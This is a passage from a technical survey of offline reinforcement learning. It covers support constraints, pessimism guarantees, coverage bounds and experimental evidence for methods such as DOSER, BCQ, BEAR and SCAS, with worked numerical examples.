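3. It penalizes the flagged action if its predicted next state is unfamiliar, or has a lower value than the state that $a^*$ leads to.
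4. It classifies all other flagged actions as beneficial and gives them a bonus.

The critic trains penalized actions towards $Q_{\min}$, which is −366 for HalfCheetah. The target for a beneficial action is

$$\eta\bigl(Q(s,a^*)+V(s'_\pi)-V(s'_{\text{id}})\bigr)$$

where $s'_\pi$ and $s'_{\text{id}}$ are the predicted next states for the flagged action and $a^*$, and $\eta=0.9$.

Suppose the supported action $a^*$ has a Q-value of 0.8 and leads to a state worth 0.81. If the flagged action leads to a familiar state worth 0.91, its target is $0.9\times(0.8+0.10)=0.81$, slightly above the Q-value of $a^*$. If it leads to a state worth 0.85, the target is only 0.76. DOSER still classifies that action as beneficial, but its target is too low to make the policy prefer it to $a^*$.

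The rule compares the values of the next states but not the immediate rewards. If two actions lead to the same state but the flagged one uses more energy and so earns 0.5 less reward, DOSER classifies it as beneficial and gives it a target of $0.9\times0.8=0.72$, although its true value is 0.3.

Wang and colleagues tested how much the selective treatment contributes by removing parts of it:

| Dataset | Penalize all flagged actions | Penalize only harmful ones, no bonus | Full DOSER |
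|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 58.8 | 61.9 | 63.0 |
| Hopper medium | 102.1 | 99.4 | 104.0 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 108.3 | 111.2 | 111.5 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 94.1 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 110.8 | 111.1 | 110.9 |

Over all nine running datasets, the averages are 91.6, 92.1 and 93.2. Selective treatment adds 1.6 points, more than a quarter of which comes from HalfCheetah medium-replay. The gain there is larger than the variation between runs, while the 0.1-point difference on Walker2d medium-expert is negligible. A larger gain on medium-replay is plausible because its data are varied and mostly poor, which leaves more room to improve on the logged actions.

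Wang and colleagues also show that actions classified as beneficial have higher Q-values than those classified as harmful. This is weak evidence that the classification is right, because DOSER trains the critic to produce this difference.

### Trusting predictions where data are missing

The main objection to DOSER is that its dynamics model learns from the same log as the critic. DOSER uses the model to predict the outcomes of actions the log does not cover, where the model is least reliable. DOSER's theoretical guarantees assume that the model's error is bounded for every state and action, including those absent from the log, which cannot be checked using the log itself.

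For example, a model trained on slow movements may predict that a fast swing brings the cup to the shelf sooner. That predicted state is familiar and has a high value, so DOSER would give the swing a bonus even though the cup would actually fall. The check for unfamiliar states cannot detect this mistake because it uses the predicted state instead of the real one.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of a worse model by stopping its training after 10,000 or 20,000 steps instead of 100,000. Returns fell on both HalfCheetah datasets they tried. On medium-replay, where selective treatment had the clearest benefit, a poorly trained model could make DOSER do worse than penalizing every flagged action.

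Wang and colleagues then added a safeguard in which five dynamics models predicted the next state, and DOSER penalized the action if their predictions differed too much. The safeguard rejected fewer than 5% of actions and did not noticeably improve returns. They take this as a sign that the model generalizes well to moderately unfamiliar actions, though they acknowledge that five models may be too few. Similar predictions are also limited evidence of accuracy, because models trained on the same log can make the same mistake.

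## How support constraints relate to pessimism in theory

Apart from checks for disagreement between models, such as DOSER's, most penalties depend on how often the operators took an action, or on how close it is to one they took. Theoretical work on *pessimism* starts from the size of the possible error instead. A pessimistic agent chooses the action with the highest

$$L(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-\Gamma(s,a)$$

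where $\hat Q$ is the estimated value and the *width* $\Gamma$ is a limit on how far that estimate is likely to be from the truth.

### What pessimism guarantees

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) studies tasks that last $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. Its algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the Bellman target from the log and subtracts the width. It then limits the result to between 0 and the most reward the remaining steps could give, and picks the action with the highest value.

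The width is valid if, with probability at least $1-\xi$, the estimated target differs from the exact one by at most $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ for every state, action and step $h$ at once. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

$$V^{*}(s_1)-V^{\hat\pi}(s_1)\le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\bigl[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\bigr]$$

where $V^*$ is the value of the best policy, $\pi^*$. If that policy meets a width of 0.001 at each of 50 steps, the learned policy loses at most 0.1.

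The proof is short when there is only one step. Let $r(a)$ be an action's true expected reward, $a^*$ the best action and $\hat a$ the action the agent chooses. Then

$$r(\hat a)\;\ge\;L(\hat a)\;\ge\;L(a^*)\;\ge\;r(a^*)-2\Gamma(a^*)$$

The first inequality holds because a valid width keeps $L$ at or below the true value, and the second because the agent chose the action with the highest $L$. The factor of 2 arises because the estimate for $a^*$ may already be too low by as much as $\Gamma$ before the agent subtracts $\Gamma$ again.

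The guarantee depends only on the widths along the best policy's path. A lot of bad behavior in the log doesn't make the bound worse, and neither does a shortage of data on bad actions. Jin and colleagues also allow the operators to change their policy in response to earlier results, as long as the logged rewards and next states come from the environment the agent will face. If the log doesn't cover the best policy, the theorem still holds, but the widths along that policy's path are so large that the bound is useless.

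A support constraint is the same rule with a very crude width:

$$\Gamma(s,a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \pi_\beta(a|s)>\epsilon\\ \infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A support constraint is equivalent to a pessimistic penalty that is infinite for unsupported actions and zero for supported ones. But pessimism's guarantee doesn't carry over, because it requires the penalty to bound the estimation error, and a penalty of zero does so only if the estimate is exact. Estimates are exact for logged actions in Fujimoto and colleagues' deterministic tabular setting, but in almost no other setting.

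### Ten thousand trials against three

Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions with rewards between 0 and 1. The log contains action A 10,000 times, with an average reward of 0.5, and action B three times, with an average of 0.9. For $n$ independent rewards, Hoeffding's inequality gives a width of

$$\Gamma=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

which the error exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. At 95% confidence, $\delta=0.05$.

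| Action | Logged uses | Average reward | Width | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.014 | 0.49 |
| B | 3 | 0.90 | 0.784 | 0.12 |

A rule that accepts every action that has positive probability picks B because B has the higher average. Pessimism picks A, but it would switch to B if the log contained at least 11 uses of B and B's average stayed the same.

A support threshold of 1% would also exclude B here, but for the wrong reason, because it depends on B's share of the log rather than the number of times B was used. If the log were a thousand times larger, with 3,000 uses of B among ten million, B would still fall below the threshold even though its lower bound would be about 0.88.

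Trusting B becomes riskier as the number of actions like it grows. Suppose the log contains 500 actions, each tried three times, with rewards distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Each action's true average reward is 0.5, but there is a 90% chance that at least one has an observed average of 0.9 or more. Jin and colleagues call this problem *spurious correlation*. The policy is learned from the same data that produces the errors, so it tends to pick actions whose rewards the data greatly overestimates. Pessimism avoids the problem in this example because no action tried three times can have a lower bound above 0.22.

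Choosing A isn't always better. Someone who started with a uniform prior over B's success rate, and counted B's record as 2.7 successes in three trials, would expect about 0.74 from B and choose it. Pessimism protects against the worst plausible case, but it means rejecting some actions that are probably better.

Hoeffding's width is also wider than necessary when rewards vary little. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls it overly pessimistic and recommends a width based on the estimated variance of the reward plus the next value. If that sum could range from 0 to 100 but has a standard deviation of only 5, the main part of the width becomes 20 times smaller. (Small samples need an extra correction. Three identical rewards have a variance of zero, which hardly proves that the fourth will be the same.)

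### An untried action with the more precise estimate

Conversely, an action outside the support can have a more precise reward estimate than one inside it. Suppose the log contains 50 uses of action −1 and 50 of action +1, and the expected reward is known to be linear in the action, $u+wa$. The best estimate at +1 is the average of the 50 rewards there. The best estimate at 0, which is not in the log, is the average of all 100 rewards, so it is more precise.

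Jin and colleagues give the width for linear models. For an action with features $\phi$, it is

$$\Gamma=\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$$

where $\beta$ sets the level of caution and $\Lambda$ adds up the outer products $\phi\phi^\top$ of the logged actions, plus a small constant on the diagonal. With features $(1,a)$, and leaving out that constant, the width is $\beta\sqrt{(1+a^2)/100}$. That is $0.10\beta$ at 0, $0.14\beta$ at −1 and +1, and $0.22\beta$ at 2.

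If the estimates at −1 and +1 are 0.50 and 0.52, the estimate at 0 is 0.51. With $\beta=1$, the lower bounds are 0.36 at −1, 0.38 at +1 and 0.41 at 0, so the pessimistic agent chooses action 0, which nobody tried and which a support constraint would forbid. The quality of this action can be reliably assessed because the reward has a known form, so Mao and colleagues' justification for such constraints, that the quality of actions outside the support can't be reliably assessed, doesn't apply here.

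The straight line is wrong in the driving example, where passing the obstacle on either side is worth 0.9 and crashing into it is worth 0. The fitted line gives all three actions a value of 0.9, and the crash has the smallest width. A pessimistic agent therefore chooses to crash. More data on passing left and right shrinks the width further without correcting the crash's estimated value.

The same log leads to a different result if the model can curve. Adding $a^2$ as a third feature, with a diagonal constant of 1, raises the width at 0 from $0.10\beta$ to $0.71\beta$, and the width stays near that value no matter how many drivers pass on either side. With $\beta=1$, the crash's lower bound is then at most 0.19. Both models fit the log equally well, so we can't use the data to decide which width to trust.

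The best theoretical argument for support constraints is that they do not depend on a correct model outside the data, although they also give up the benefit of having one.

### BEAR's two-part bound

Kumar and colleagues derived their bound for BEAR without using error widths. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the constraint permits. If $\delta(s,a)$ is at least as large as the Bellman error in every round of training, the expected gap between the learned policy's value and the best possible value is eventually at most

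$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Bigl[C(\Pi)\,\mathbb E_{\mu}\bigl[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb E_\pi[\delta(s,a)]\bigr]+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi)\Bigr]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the data. The concentrability coefficient $C(\Pi)$ measures how much more often the permitted policies can visit a state than the data do. It is 1 if only the behavior policy is permitted and infinite if a permitted policy can reach a state that the data never include. The constant $\alpha(\Pi)$ measures lost optimality. It is the largest change in any Bellman target, computed with the true optimal values, when the next action has to come from a permitted policy.

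A stricter constraint lowers $C(\Pi)$ but may raise $\alpha(\Pi)$. Suppose the operators use the best grip 1% of the time, and its value is 0.1 higher than that of the next best grip. A support threshold of 2% excludes the best grip. With $\gamma=0.99$, excluding it makes $\alpha(\Pi)$ about 0.1 and adds about 10 to the bound, and more data don't reduce that term.

The bound is too loose for choosing a threshold in practice. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound's leading factor is 9,900. Even with perfect coverage and a Bellman error of 0.01, the first term is 99, while no return can exceed 100 if rewards are at most 1.

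For a support constraint with threshold $\epsilon$, Kumar and colleagues also prove that

$$C(\Pi_\epsilon)\le C(\pi_\beta)\left(1+\frac{\gamma\,(1-\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)\,f(\epsilon)}\right)$$

Here $f(\epsilon)$ is the frequency in the data of the rarest state that a permitted policy can reach. If $f(\epsilon)$ stays at 0.001, raising the threshold from 1% to 10% lowers the factor in parentheses only from about 98,000 to 89,000. The higher threshold may also cut off the rarest states. If that raises $f(\epsilon)$ to 0.01, the factor falls to about 8,900, so most of the benefit comes from excluding those states.

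### Why rare states need their own threshold

A threshold on action probabilities doesn't control $f(\epsilon)$ directly. One reachable state with a frequency of one in a million is enough to push it to around 100 million. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues) singles out this term in BEAR's analysis and removes it with a threshold on the joint density of states and actions. If a state-action pair's estimated density $\hat\mu(s,a)$ is below $b$, the method sets its value to 0, the lowest possible value when rewards can't be negative, both in the Bellman target and when choosing the policy.

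Thresholding only the action probability can fail when some states are rarely visited. In experiments on two tiny decision processes, such states began to appear in the log as it grew, with one or two samples each. Methods that used only this threshold relied on values estimated from those few samples, so their success rate fell as data accumulated and recovered only when the log was very large. A filter on the joint probability of state and action found the best policy in both processes.

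The guarantee compares the learned policy with any policy that rarely leaves the covered pairs. If a best policy leaves them with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and the function classes are rich enough, the loss is at most of order

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3}\left(\frac{U}{b}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{U}{b}\,\epsilon_\mu+\varepsilon\right)$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible value, $U$ is the highest density that any policy can give a pair, $\epsilon_\mu$ is the error in the density estimate, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, and $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\Pi|$ count the candidate Q-functions and policies. The tradeoff is the same as BEAR's, but the user now controls coverage through $b$. Halving $b$ doubles the first two terms and may reduce $\varepsilon$ by admitting more of the best policy's actions.

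In problems with finitely many states, Liu and colleagues suggest $b=n_0/n$, which requires $n_0$ examples of a pair. With $n_0=10$, the filter would reject B in the earlier example and pick A, but it would still treat 11 examples and 10,000 as equally good. A fixed $n_0$ also doesn't fit the theorem well, because the first term of the bound scales as $\sqrt n/n_0$. The bound therefore improves with more data only if $n_0$ rises faster than $\sqrt n$.

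They also tested the idea on Hopper by adding a filter to BCQ, which already avoids improbable actions. The filter excluded the next state's value if that state was among the least typical 2% in the log. Plain BCQ improved on cloning but lost its gains as training continued, while the filtered version kept its gains. The two methods differed only in this filter, so the result is fairly direct evidence that rare states matter, although it comes from one task and five seeds.

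### Staying near the operators as a crude form of pessimism

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) explains why overestimates do more harm than underestimates. An agent can underestimate most policies and still do well if it estimates the value of one good policy accurately, but a single overestimated policy is enough to mislead it. Without pessimism, guaranteeing good performance therefore requires accurate value estimates for every policy, including very bad ones that a sensible operator would not demonstrate.

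They compare two remedies. *Uncertainty-aware* methods subtract an error width that shrinks as data accumulate. *Proximal* methods subtract a penalty for departing from the operators' behavior,

$$\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\hat\pi_\beta)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where TV is the total variation distance in the current state and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The proximal penalty turns out to be an uncertainty-aware penalty with the least informative width possible, $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this treats every Q-value as uncertain by 100, even after a million trials.

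At full strength, such a penalty offsets any possible gain from changing the policy. If $\alpha=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, moving 10% of the probability to other actions incurs a penalty of $0.01\times0.1/0.0001=10$. The maximum gain is 10% of the largest possible difference in value, which is also 10. Buckman and colleagues show that the method is identical to imitation when $\alpha\geq1-\gamma$.

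With a smaller $\alpha$ the policy can improve, but the penalty doesn't shrink as data grows, so the policy may miss the optimum even with infinite data. Consistent with this, in experiments in a small gridworld with logs of up to 200,000 transitions, the uncertainty-aware method approached the optimum with more data, but the proximal method didn't.

This criticism applies more to density constraints than to support constraints. A support constraint doesn't penalize a policy for changing the frequencies of supported actions, so with enough data it can reach the best policy that uses only supported actions. But it excludes any action whose probability under the behavior policy is below a fixed threshold, however many examples of that action accumulate.

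Some recent methods accept a bias towards the operators' logged actions to avoid excessive pessimism. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) combines CQL's penalty with targets that follow the logged actions for several steps before switching to the learned policy. Without the penalty, these targets converge to the value of a mixed policy that follows the operators with probability $\lambda$ and the learned policy otherwise. For example, if $\lambda=0.5$ and the operators choose a good action 10% of the time while the learned policy always chooses it, the mixed policy chooses it 55% of the time.

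Kim and Oh argue that values closer to the operators' need only a mild penalty, which reduces underestimation. They report a guarantee that the mixture does at least as well as the behavior policy, but this doesn't automatically extend to the learned policy alone. They also report better D4RL results than single-step methods.

### Covering one good policy

Older guarantees assumed that the data cover every policy the agent might consider. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, need coverage of only one good policy. They measure it by

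$$C^*=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

where $d^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ is how often the best policy visits a state and takes an action there, and $\mu(s,a)$ is how often the data do. With data from the best policy itself, $C^*=1$.

If a log contains a hundred actions equally often and one of them is best, $C^*=100$. Adding a bad action that the log never contains makes the older, all-policy coefficient infinite, because some policy could choose it, but leaves $C^*$ at 100. In a one-step problem like this, a pessimistic method loses at most about $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ after $N$ samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. With 10,000 samples, this bound is 0.1, and the log contains the best action about 100 times.

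No method can improve on this rate if $C^*$ is at least 2. If $C^*$ is below 2, the logging policy chooses the best action more than half the time, and copying the most common action in the log does far better. For example, if the policy chooses the best action with probability 0.9 and the log has 100 samples, the chance that another action is more common is less than $e^{-51}$, while the pessimistic rate is still about 0.11.

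Copying works here because competent operators' habits are evidence about which action is good, and an error width doesn't reflect that evidence. But the frequencies alone don't show whether the operators were competent. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that their pessimistic rule can't be optimal over the whole range of $C^*$ without information about where in that range $C^*$ lies. When there are at least two situations to learn about, pessimism adapts to both expert and mixed data without this information.

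For longer tasks, they prove upper and lower bounds on the error. With 1,000 states, $\gamma=0.99$ and $C^*=2$, the bounds imply that reducing the worst-case loss to 1 out of a possible 100 takes between about 1 billion and 20 trillion samples, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The largest D4RL locomotion datasets have 2 million transitions. These figures are for the hardest problems of that size, so they don't predict results on Hopper, but they do show that the theory explains little of the practical success.

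### When coverage is not enough

Jin and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is a linear problem and a dataset on which the expected loss is at least a constant times the uncertainty along the best policy's path. Pessimism matches this lower bound up to a factor that depends mainly on the number of features and steps. The bound is for the worst case, so another method may do better on a typical problem.

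The results get worse when a critic has to generalize between states. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, prove that even when the data cover every policy and the critic can represent the true Q-values, the number of samples that any algorithm needs can grow with the number of states. With continuous states, the number of samples needed has no limit. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that learning from a fixed log can be exponentially harder than learning online, even when the true Q-values are linear in known features.

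The positive results avoid these limits by making additional assumptions. Liu and colleagues assume *completeness*, meaning that a Bellman update of any function the critic can represent gives another function it can represent, at least approximately. Jin and colleagues' linear model has this property by definition, because both its rewards and its transition probabilities are linear in the features. Keeping the policy inside the support therefore isn't enough for a guarantee, because the critic must also generalize correctly among the supported actions.

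### Widths for neural networks

How well a pessimistic method works is limited by the quality of its width, and usable widths with proofs exist mainly for tables, linear models and kernel methods. Even these are large. In Jin and colleagues' linear guarantee, the width's multiplier $\beta$ is proportional to the number of features times the number of steps. With 100 of each, $\beta$ is about 10,000 before constants and logarithms, so reducing the width of a frequently observed feature to 1 takes about 100 million observations. Researchers using these formulas usually treat $\beta$ as a setting to tune, which is difficult with only logged data.

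Buckman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the only width anyone could compute for neural networks was the trivial one. They expected better uncertainty estimates to make proximal methods obsolete, but that hasn't happened so far. Methods from 2025 and 2026 such as OSC, Flow Actor-Critic and DOSER still rely on estimates of the operators' behavior. Substitutes for a true width, such as disagreement among critics or the prediction error in SAC-RND, can rank actions usefully but do not bound the error, as Fujimoto and colleagues' test with ensembles of critics on Hopper showed.

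### Fine-tuning language models on fixed preferences

The same choice of penalty arises in fine-tuning a language model on a fixed set of human comparisons between answers. A common method, direct preference optimization, in effect maximizes an estimated reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that this penalty is too weak against overrated answers, and add a chi-squared divergence to it. Suppose the original model gives an answer with probability one in a million, the estimated reward overrates it by 1 compared with all others, and $\beta=0.05$. Under the KL penalty alone, the best policy gives that answer 99.8% of the time. With the added term, its probability rises only about 18-fold, to 0.002%. The chi-squared divergence grows with the average ratio between the new and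 old probabilities, so penalizing it amounts to penalizing poor coverage. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires coverage of only one good policy. However, their penalty restrains a rare answer just as strongly when it really is better. Behavior-supported regularization, the 2025 method that gives unsupported actions the lowest possible value, avoids this for any answer it classifies as supported, but gives no protection against a supported answer whose reward estimate rests on very few comparisons.

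## Evidence that support constraints keep agents within their competence

Theory guarantees little for agents with neural critics, so the case for support constraints rests mostly on experiments. Keeping an agent within its competence involves three claims, and each needs its own test:

- The running agent chooses supported actions. Lin and colleagues measured the flagged share of several policies, though only in logged states.
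- The agent's value estimates match what it earns. Fujimoto and colleagues checked this for BCQ, and so did Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, for a method called SCAS.
- The agent does at least as well as the behavior policy. Testing this takes the behavior policy's own return, which the BCQ paper includes. So do Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Many later papers compare with a cloned policy instead, which is only a rough substitute.

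A high benchmark score alone doesn't show that the agent's actions were supported or that its value estimates were accurate.

### BCQ against its demonstrators

Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on the three kinds of data where DDPG had failed, using one set of hyperparameters for all three. They compared it with DDPG, a deep Q-network (DQN) that chose among discretized actions, and two cloned policies. BCQ matched or beat the average return of the logged episodes in every test. It beat every other method except on expert data, where cloning did best.

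On Hopper, BCQ's value estimates stayed stable, while those of DDPG and DQN did not. The BCQ paper plots BCQ's estimates next to its actual returns but doesn't quantify the gap or report how often BCQ chose supported actions.

A fourth dataset contained 100,000 transitions of imperfect demonstrations, collected by an expert policy with 30% of its actions chosen at random and noise (scale 0.3) added to the rest. DDPG, DQN and the cloned policies did poorly on this data, while BCQ clearly outperformed the noisy demonstrator.

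The cloned policies probably failed because they averaged the expert's actions with random ones. If the expert's command is 0.8 and the 30% of commands that are random average zero, a network trained on squared error learns $0.7\times0.8=0.56$. BCQ avoids this by choosing among ten separate candidates. If its CVAE reproduces the mixture, about seven of them resemble the expert's actions, and the chance that all ten are random is about 6 in a million. The critic then has to reject the random candidates, and the logged outcomes of random actions provide evidence against them.

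For the same reason, this dataset hardly tests the support constraint. Random actions can fall anywhere in the permitted range, so no action is strictly unsupported. BCQ's success shows that it can distinguish good supported actions from bad ones.

Beating the behavior policy was also easier than it sounds, because the logged episodes included exploration noise and BCQ ran without any. An agent that only recovered the demonstrator's intended actions would have beaten that policy too.

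### One behavior policy on nine Atari games

Fujimoto and colleagues used a stricter comparison in their Atari benchmark. They trained a DQN agent online for 10 million steps, then fixed its weights and had it collect 10 million new transitions. In 80% of episodes the agent chose a random action 20% of the time, and in the rest it almost never did. They then trained several offline methods on this data and compared them with the DQN agent, with and without its exploration noise.

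Three standard off-policy methods did poorly. Even the best, QR-DQN, which learns a distribution of returns instead of an average, generally scored below the noisy behavior policy. An earlier study had found that such methods work well offline, but it trained them on an agent's whole learning history of 50 million transitions, which covers far more varied behavior.

KL-Control, which keeps the policy close to a clone of the behavior policy, often started well and then failed. Its value estimates became hugely negative in the games where it failed, but stayed stable in Enduro and Seaquest, where it did well. Constraining the policy towards the behavior policy therefore did not ensure sensible values.

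The paper also introduced a version of BCQ for discrete actions. It permits an action only if

$$\frac{\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)}{\max_{a'}\hat\pi_\beta(a'|s)}>\tau$$

with $\tau=0.3$. An action therefore needs at least 30% of the most common action's probability. This version beat the other offline methods in all nine games. In most of them, however, it only matched the DQN agent without noise. Fujimoto and colleagues describe this as closer to "robust imitation" than to true offline reinforcement learning.

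The threshold makes this outcome almost inevitable. Even in the noisy episodes, the DQN agent takes its preferred action with a probability of at least 0.8, which leaves at most 0.2 for all the others. Any other action is therefore at most 0.25 times as likely as the preferred one, which is below the threshold. With a perfect behavior model, BCQ would rule out every other action and copy the noise-free agent exactly. BCQ can act differently only where its behavior model fails to distinguish between states in which the agent prefers different actions.

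The benchmark supports the claim that a constrained agent can do as well as its behavior policy, but it gives little evidence that the agent can do better. The paper doesn't compare value estimates with discounted returns, so the benchmark shows only whether the estimates were stable.

Later results show that constrained methods can still do worse than imitation. Mao and colleagues report that behavior cloning scored 56.8 on D4RL's AntMaze umaze-diverse dataset, while TD3+BC scored 47.0 and CQL 10.2.

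### Support and success at different settings

The strictest constraint is not always the best. Lin and colleagues found that on Cube Double, the task with two cubes, the CQL penalty that gives the lowest flagged share can differ from the one that gives the most success. They left the actor's objective unchanged, so the penalty could affect the policy only through the critic.

The flagged share was measured in 32 states, each from the middle of a different logged trajectory. This tests the policy in familiar states rather than in the states it reaches on its own.

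The two measurements also used different actions, because Lin and colleagues sampled randomly from the policy to measure support but ran it deterministically to measure success. A policy whose most likely action is well supported can still have a high flagged share if its random samples spread widely. The result shows that tuning for one measure can give a poor setting for the other, but it comes from one task, and the paper only plots the curves.

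Lin and colleagues suggest removing the conflict from training. They train a flow model to clone the behavior policy, freeze the model, and train a critic separately. At each step, the frozen model proposes $N$ actions and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value. IDQL and EMaQ select actions in much the same way.

This procedure limits how often the agent can leave typical behavior. If a detector flags 5% of the cloned model's actions, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent proposals is flagged is $1-0.95^N$. The agent's flagged share can't exceed that, even if the critic always favors flagged actions. The table compares this limit with the success rates that Lin and colleagues measured on Cube Double using an IQL critic:

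| Proposals per step | Success rate | Highest possible flagged share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5% |
| 2 | 69.3% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 18.5% |
| 8 | 69.3% | 34% |
| 16 | 68.8% | 56% |
| 32 | 62.4% | 81% |

Choosing the better of two proposals raised success from 5% to 69%. This improvement depended on the critic, because picking at random from 32 proposals succeeded only 6.7% of the time. At least 90% of the chosen actions must have been typical of the cloned policy, so most of the improvement on this task didn't depend on unusual actions.

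Success fell when there were more than four proposals. Lin and colleagues attribute this to larger sets containing more OOD actions, which the critic tends to overrate. But they didn't measure what share of the chosen actions were flagged, and errors in ranking supported actions could also cause a decline.

Over 30 OGBench tasks, this approach raised the average success rate with an IQL critic from 47.9% to 68.5%. Those figures need some caution:

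- Lin and colleagues chose the best number of proposals for each task from the same runs that they report, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic.
- On a puzzle task, adding the same selection step to the original IQL policy raised its success from 32% to 71.6%. The cloned model reached 78.2%, a difference within the variation between runs. Most of the gain there came from the selection step, not from keeping the critic out of the actor's training.
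- Contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains its actor with the critic in the usual way, did better on both mazes. It succeeded 88.0% of the time on the large AntMaze, where the best variant of the new approach reached 49%.

On two maze tasks with a simulated humanoid, however, plain cloning succeeded 13% and 8% of the time, and success fell to zero on both when a Q-learning critic chose among the cloned model's proposals. If the critic ranks actions badly, an agent can choose from plausible actions at every step and still do worse than the policy it copied.

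The approach also has a ceiling, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge. The critic can't select a good action that the cloned model never proposes.

### When the critic is not the main problem

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) separates three reasons for poor performance. The value estimates may be wrong, the policy may use them poorly, or it may handle unfamiliar states badly when it runs. Constraints on unsupported actions mainly address wrong value estimates.

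To compare these causes, they varied the amount of data for training the critic and the policy independently. They used critics whose training doesn't involve the learned policy, so they could combine each critic with different ways of obtaining a policy:

- Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), as in IQL.
- DDPG+BC, which adds a cloning term to the actor's objective, like TD3+BC.
- Sampling from a cloned policy and taking the highest-rated action, as in EMaQ.

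DDPG+BC did at least about as well as AWR in 15 of 16 settings. These are four of the average scores:

| Task and critic | AWR | DDPG+BC | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah with exploratory data, one-step critic | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Cheetah with exploratory data, IQL critic | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Large AntMaze, IQL critic | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| D4RL Hopper, IQL critic | 53 | 52 | 43 |

AWR learns only from actions in the log, while DDPG+BC can move beyond them if the critic's estimate rises enough. The results suggest that imitating only logged actions can leave some of the critic's information unused. The largest gains in these rows come from exploratory data, where the critic is trained on more kinds of action. The study measures return, not how many of DDPG+BC's actions were unsupported.

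Lin and colleagues favor sampling, but it was best in only one of these four rows. Its advantage in their experiments may therefore depend on the task or on the flow model that generates candidate actions.

Park and colleagues also conclude that offline policies are often close to optimal in states like the logged ones, so performance depends mainly on what the policy does in new states. They recommend collecting data that cover more states, even if the behavior is poor, and using methods that keep improving the policy with the critic while the policy runs. A stricter action constraint doesn't address behavior in new states, because it applies to actions in states the log covers.

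### How supported actions lead to unfamiliar states

Suppose the operators of a robot arm move it 1 cm left or right at random on each of 50 steps. Each move has a 50% probability in every state, so no support constraint would exclude either. The moves mostly cancel, so the arm usually ends within about 14 cm of where it started. Even in a log of 10,000 episodes, the furthest it gets to the right is typically about 27 cm.

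A policy that moves right on every step takes only actions that an operator takes 50% of the time. After about 27 steps it leaves the region the log covers, and after 50 it is 50 cm from the start. An operator would move right 50 times in a row about once in $10^{15}$ episodes. A learned behavior model won't detect this, because it will probably have generalized the even split to positions further right and will assign the next move a probability of about 50% too.

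Fujimoto and colleagues' strict rule keeps an agent in logged states when the environment is deterministic and has finitely many states. The policy takes only actions logged in its current state, so each action leads to a logged next state. This protection is lost if a method also accepts actions similar to logged ones, or estimates action probabilities with a model.

Mao and colleagues list other ways to reach unfamiliar states. A constraint may let some unsupported actions through. The starting state may not be in the log, or a supported action may have an unusual random outcome. Wind or a person may also push the robot off course. Standard training doesn't teach the policy what to do in such states, so its next action can take it further from the data.

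Small deviations can grow quickly. If a misplaced arm drifts 10% further from the data at each step, a 1 mm deviation becomes about 117 mm after 50 steps. If the policy instead corrects 10% of the deviation at each step, only about 0.005 mm remains.

### Teaching the policy to return

SCAS trains the policy to make such corrections. For a logged state $s$ and next state $s'$, it adds random noise to $s$ to get a nearby state $\hat s$. A dynamics model $M$ predicts where the policy's action leads from $\hat s$, and SCAS penalizes the distance between that prediction and $s'$:

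$$\max_\pi\ (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E\bigl[Q(s,\pi(s))\bigr]-\lambda\,\mathbb E\Bigl[e^{\alpha(V(s')-V(s))}\,\|M(\hat s,\pi(\hat s))-s'\|^2\Bigr]$$

If the log contains a move from 10 cm to 11 cm and the noise changes the starting point to 10.3 cm, the policy learns to move 0.7 cm instead of 1 cm. The exponential gives more weight to transitions that lead to better states. With $\alpha=5$, increasing the gain in value by 0.2 multiplies the weight by about 2.7. Mao and colleagues found that $\alpha$ had to be fairly large for good performance, though a value of 10 did worse.

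They prove that in a deterministic environment with tabular states, the ideal version of this penalty keeps the policy within the support in logged states. The resulting policy is

$$\pi(a|s)\propto\pi_\beta(a|s)\,e^{\alpha V(M(s,a))}$$

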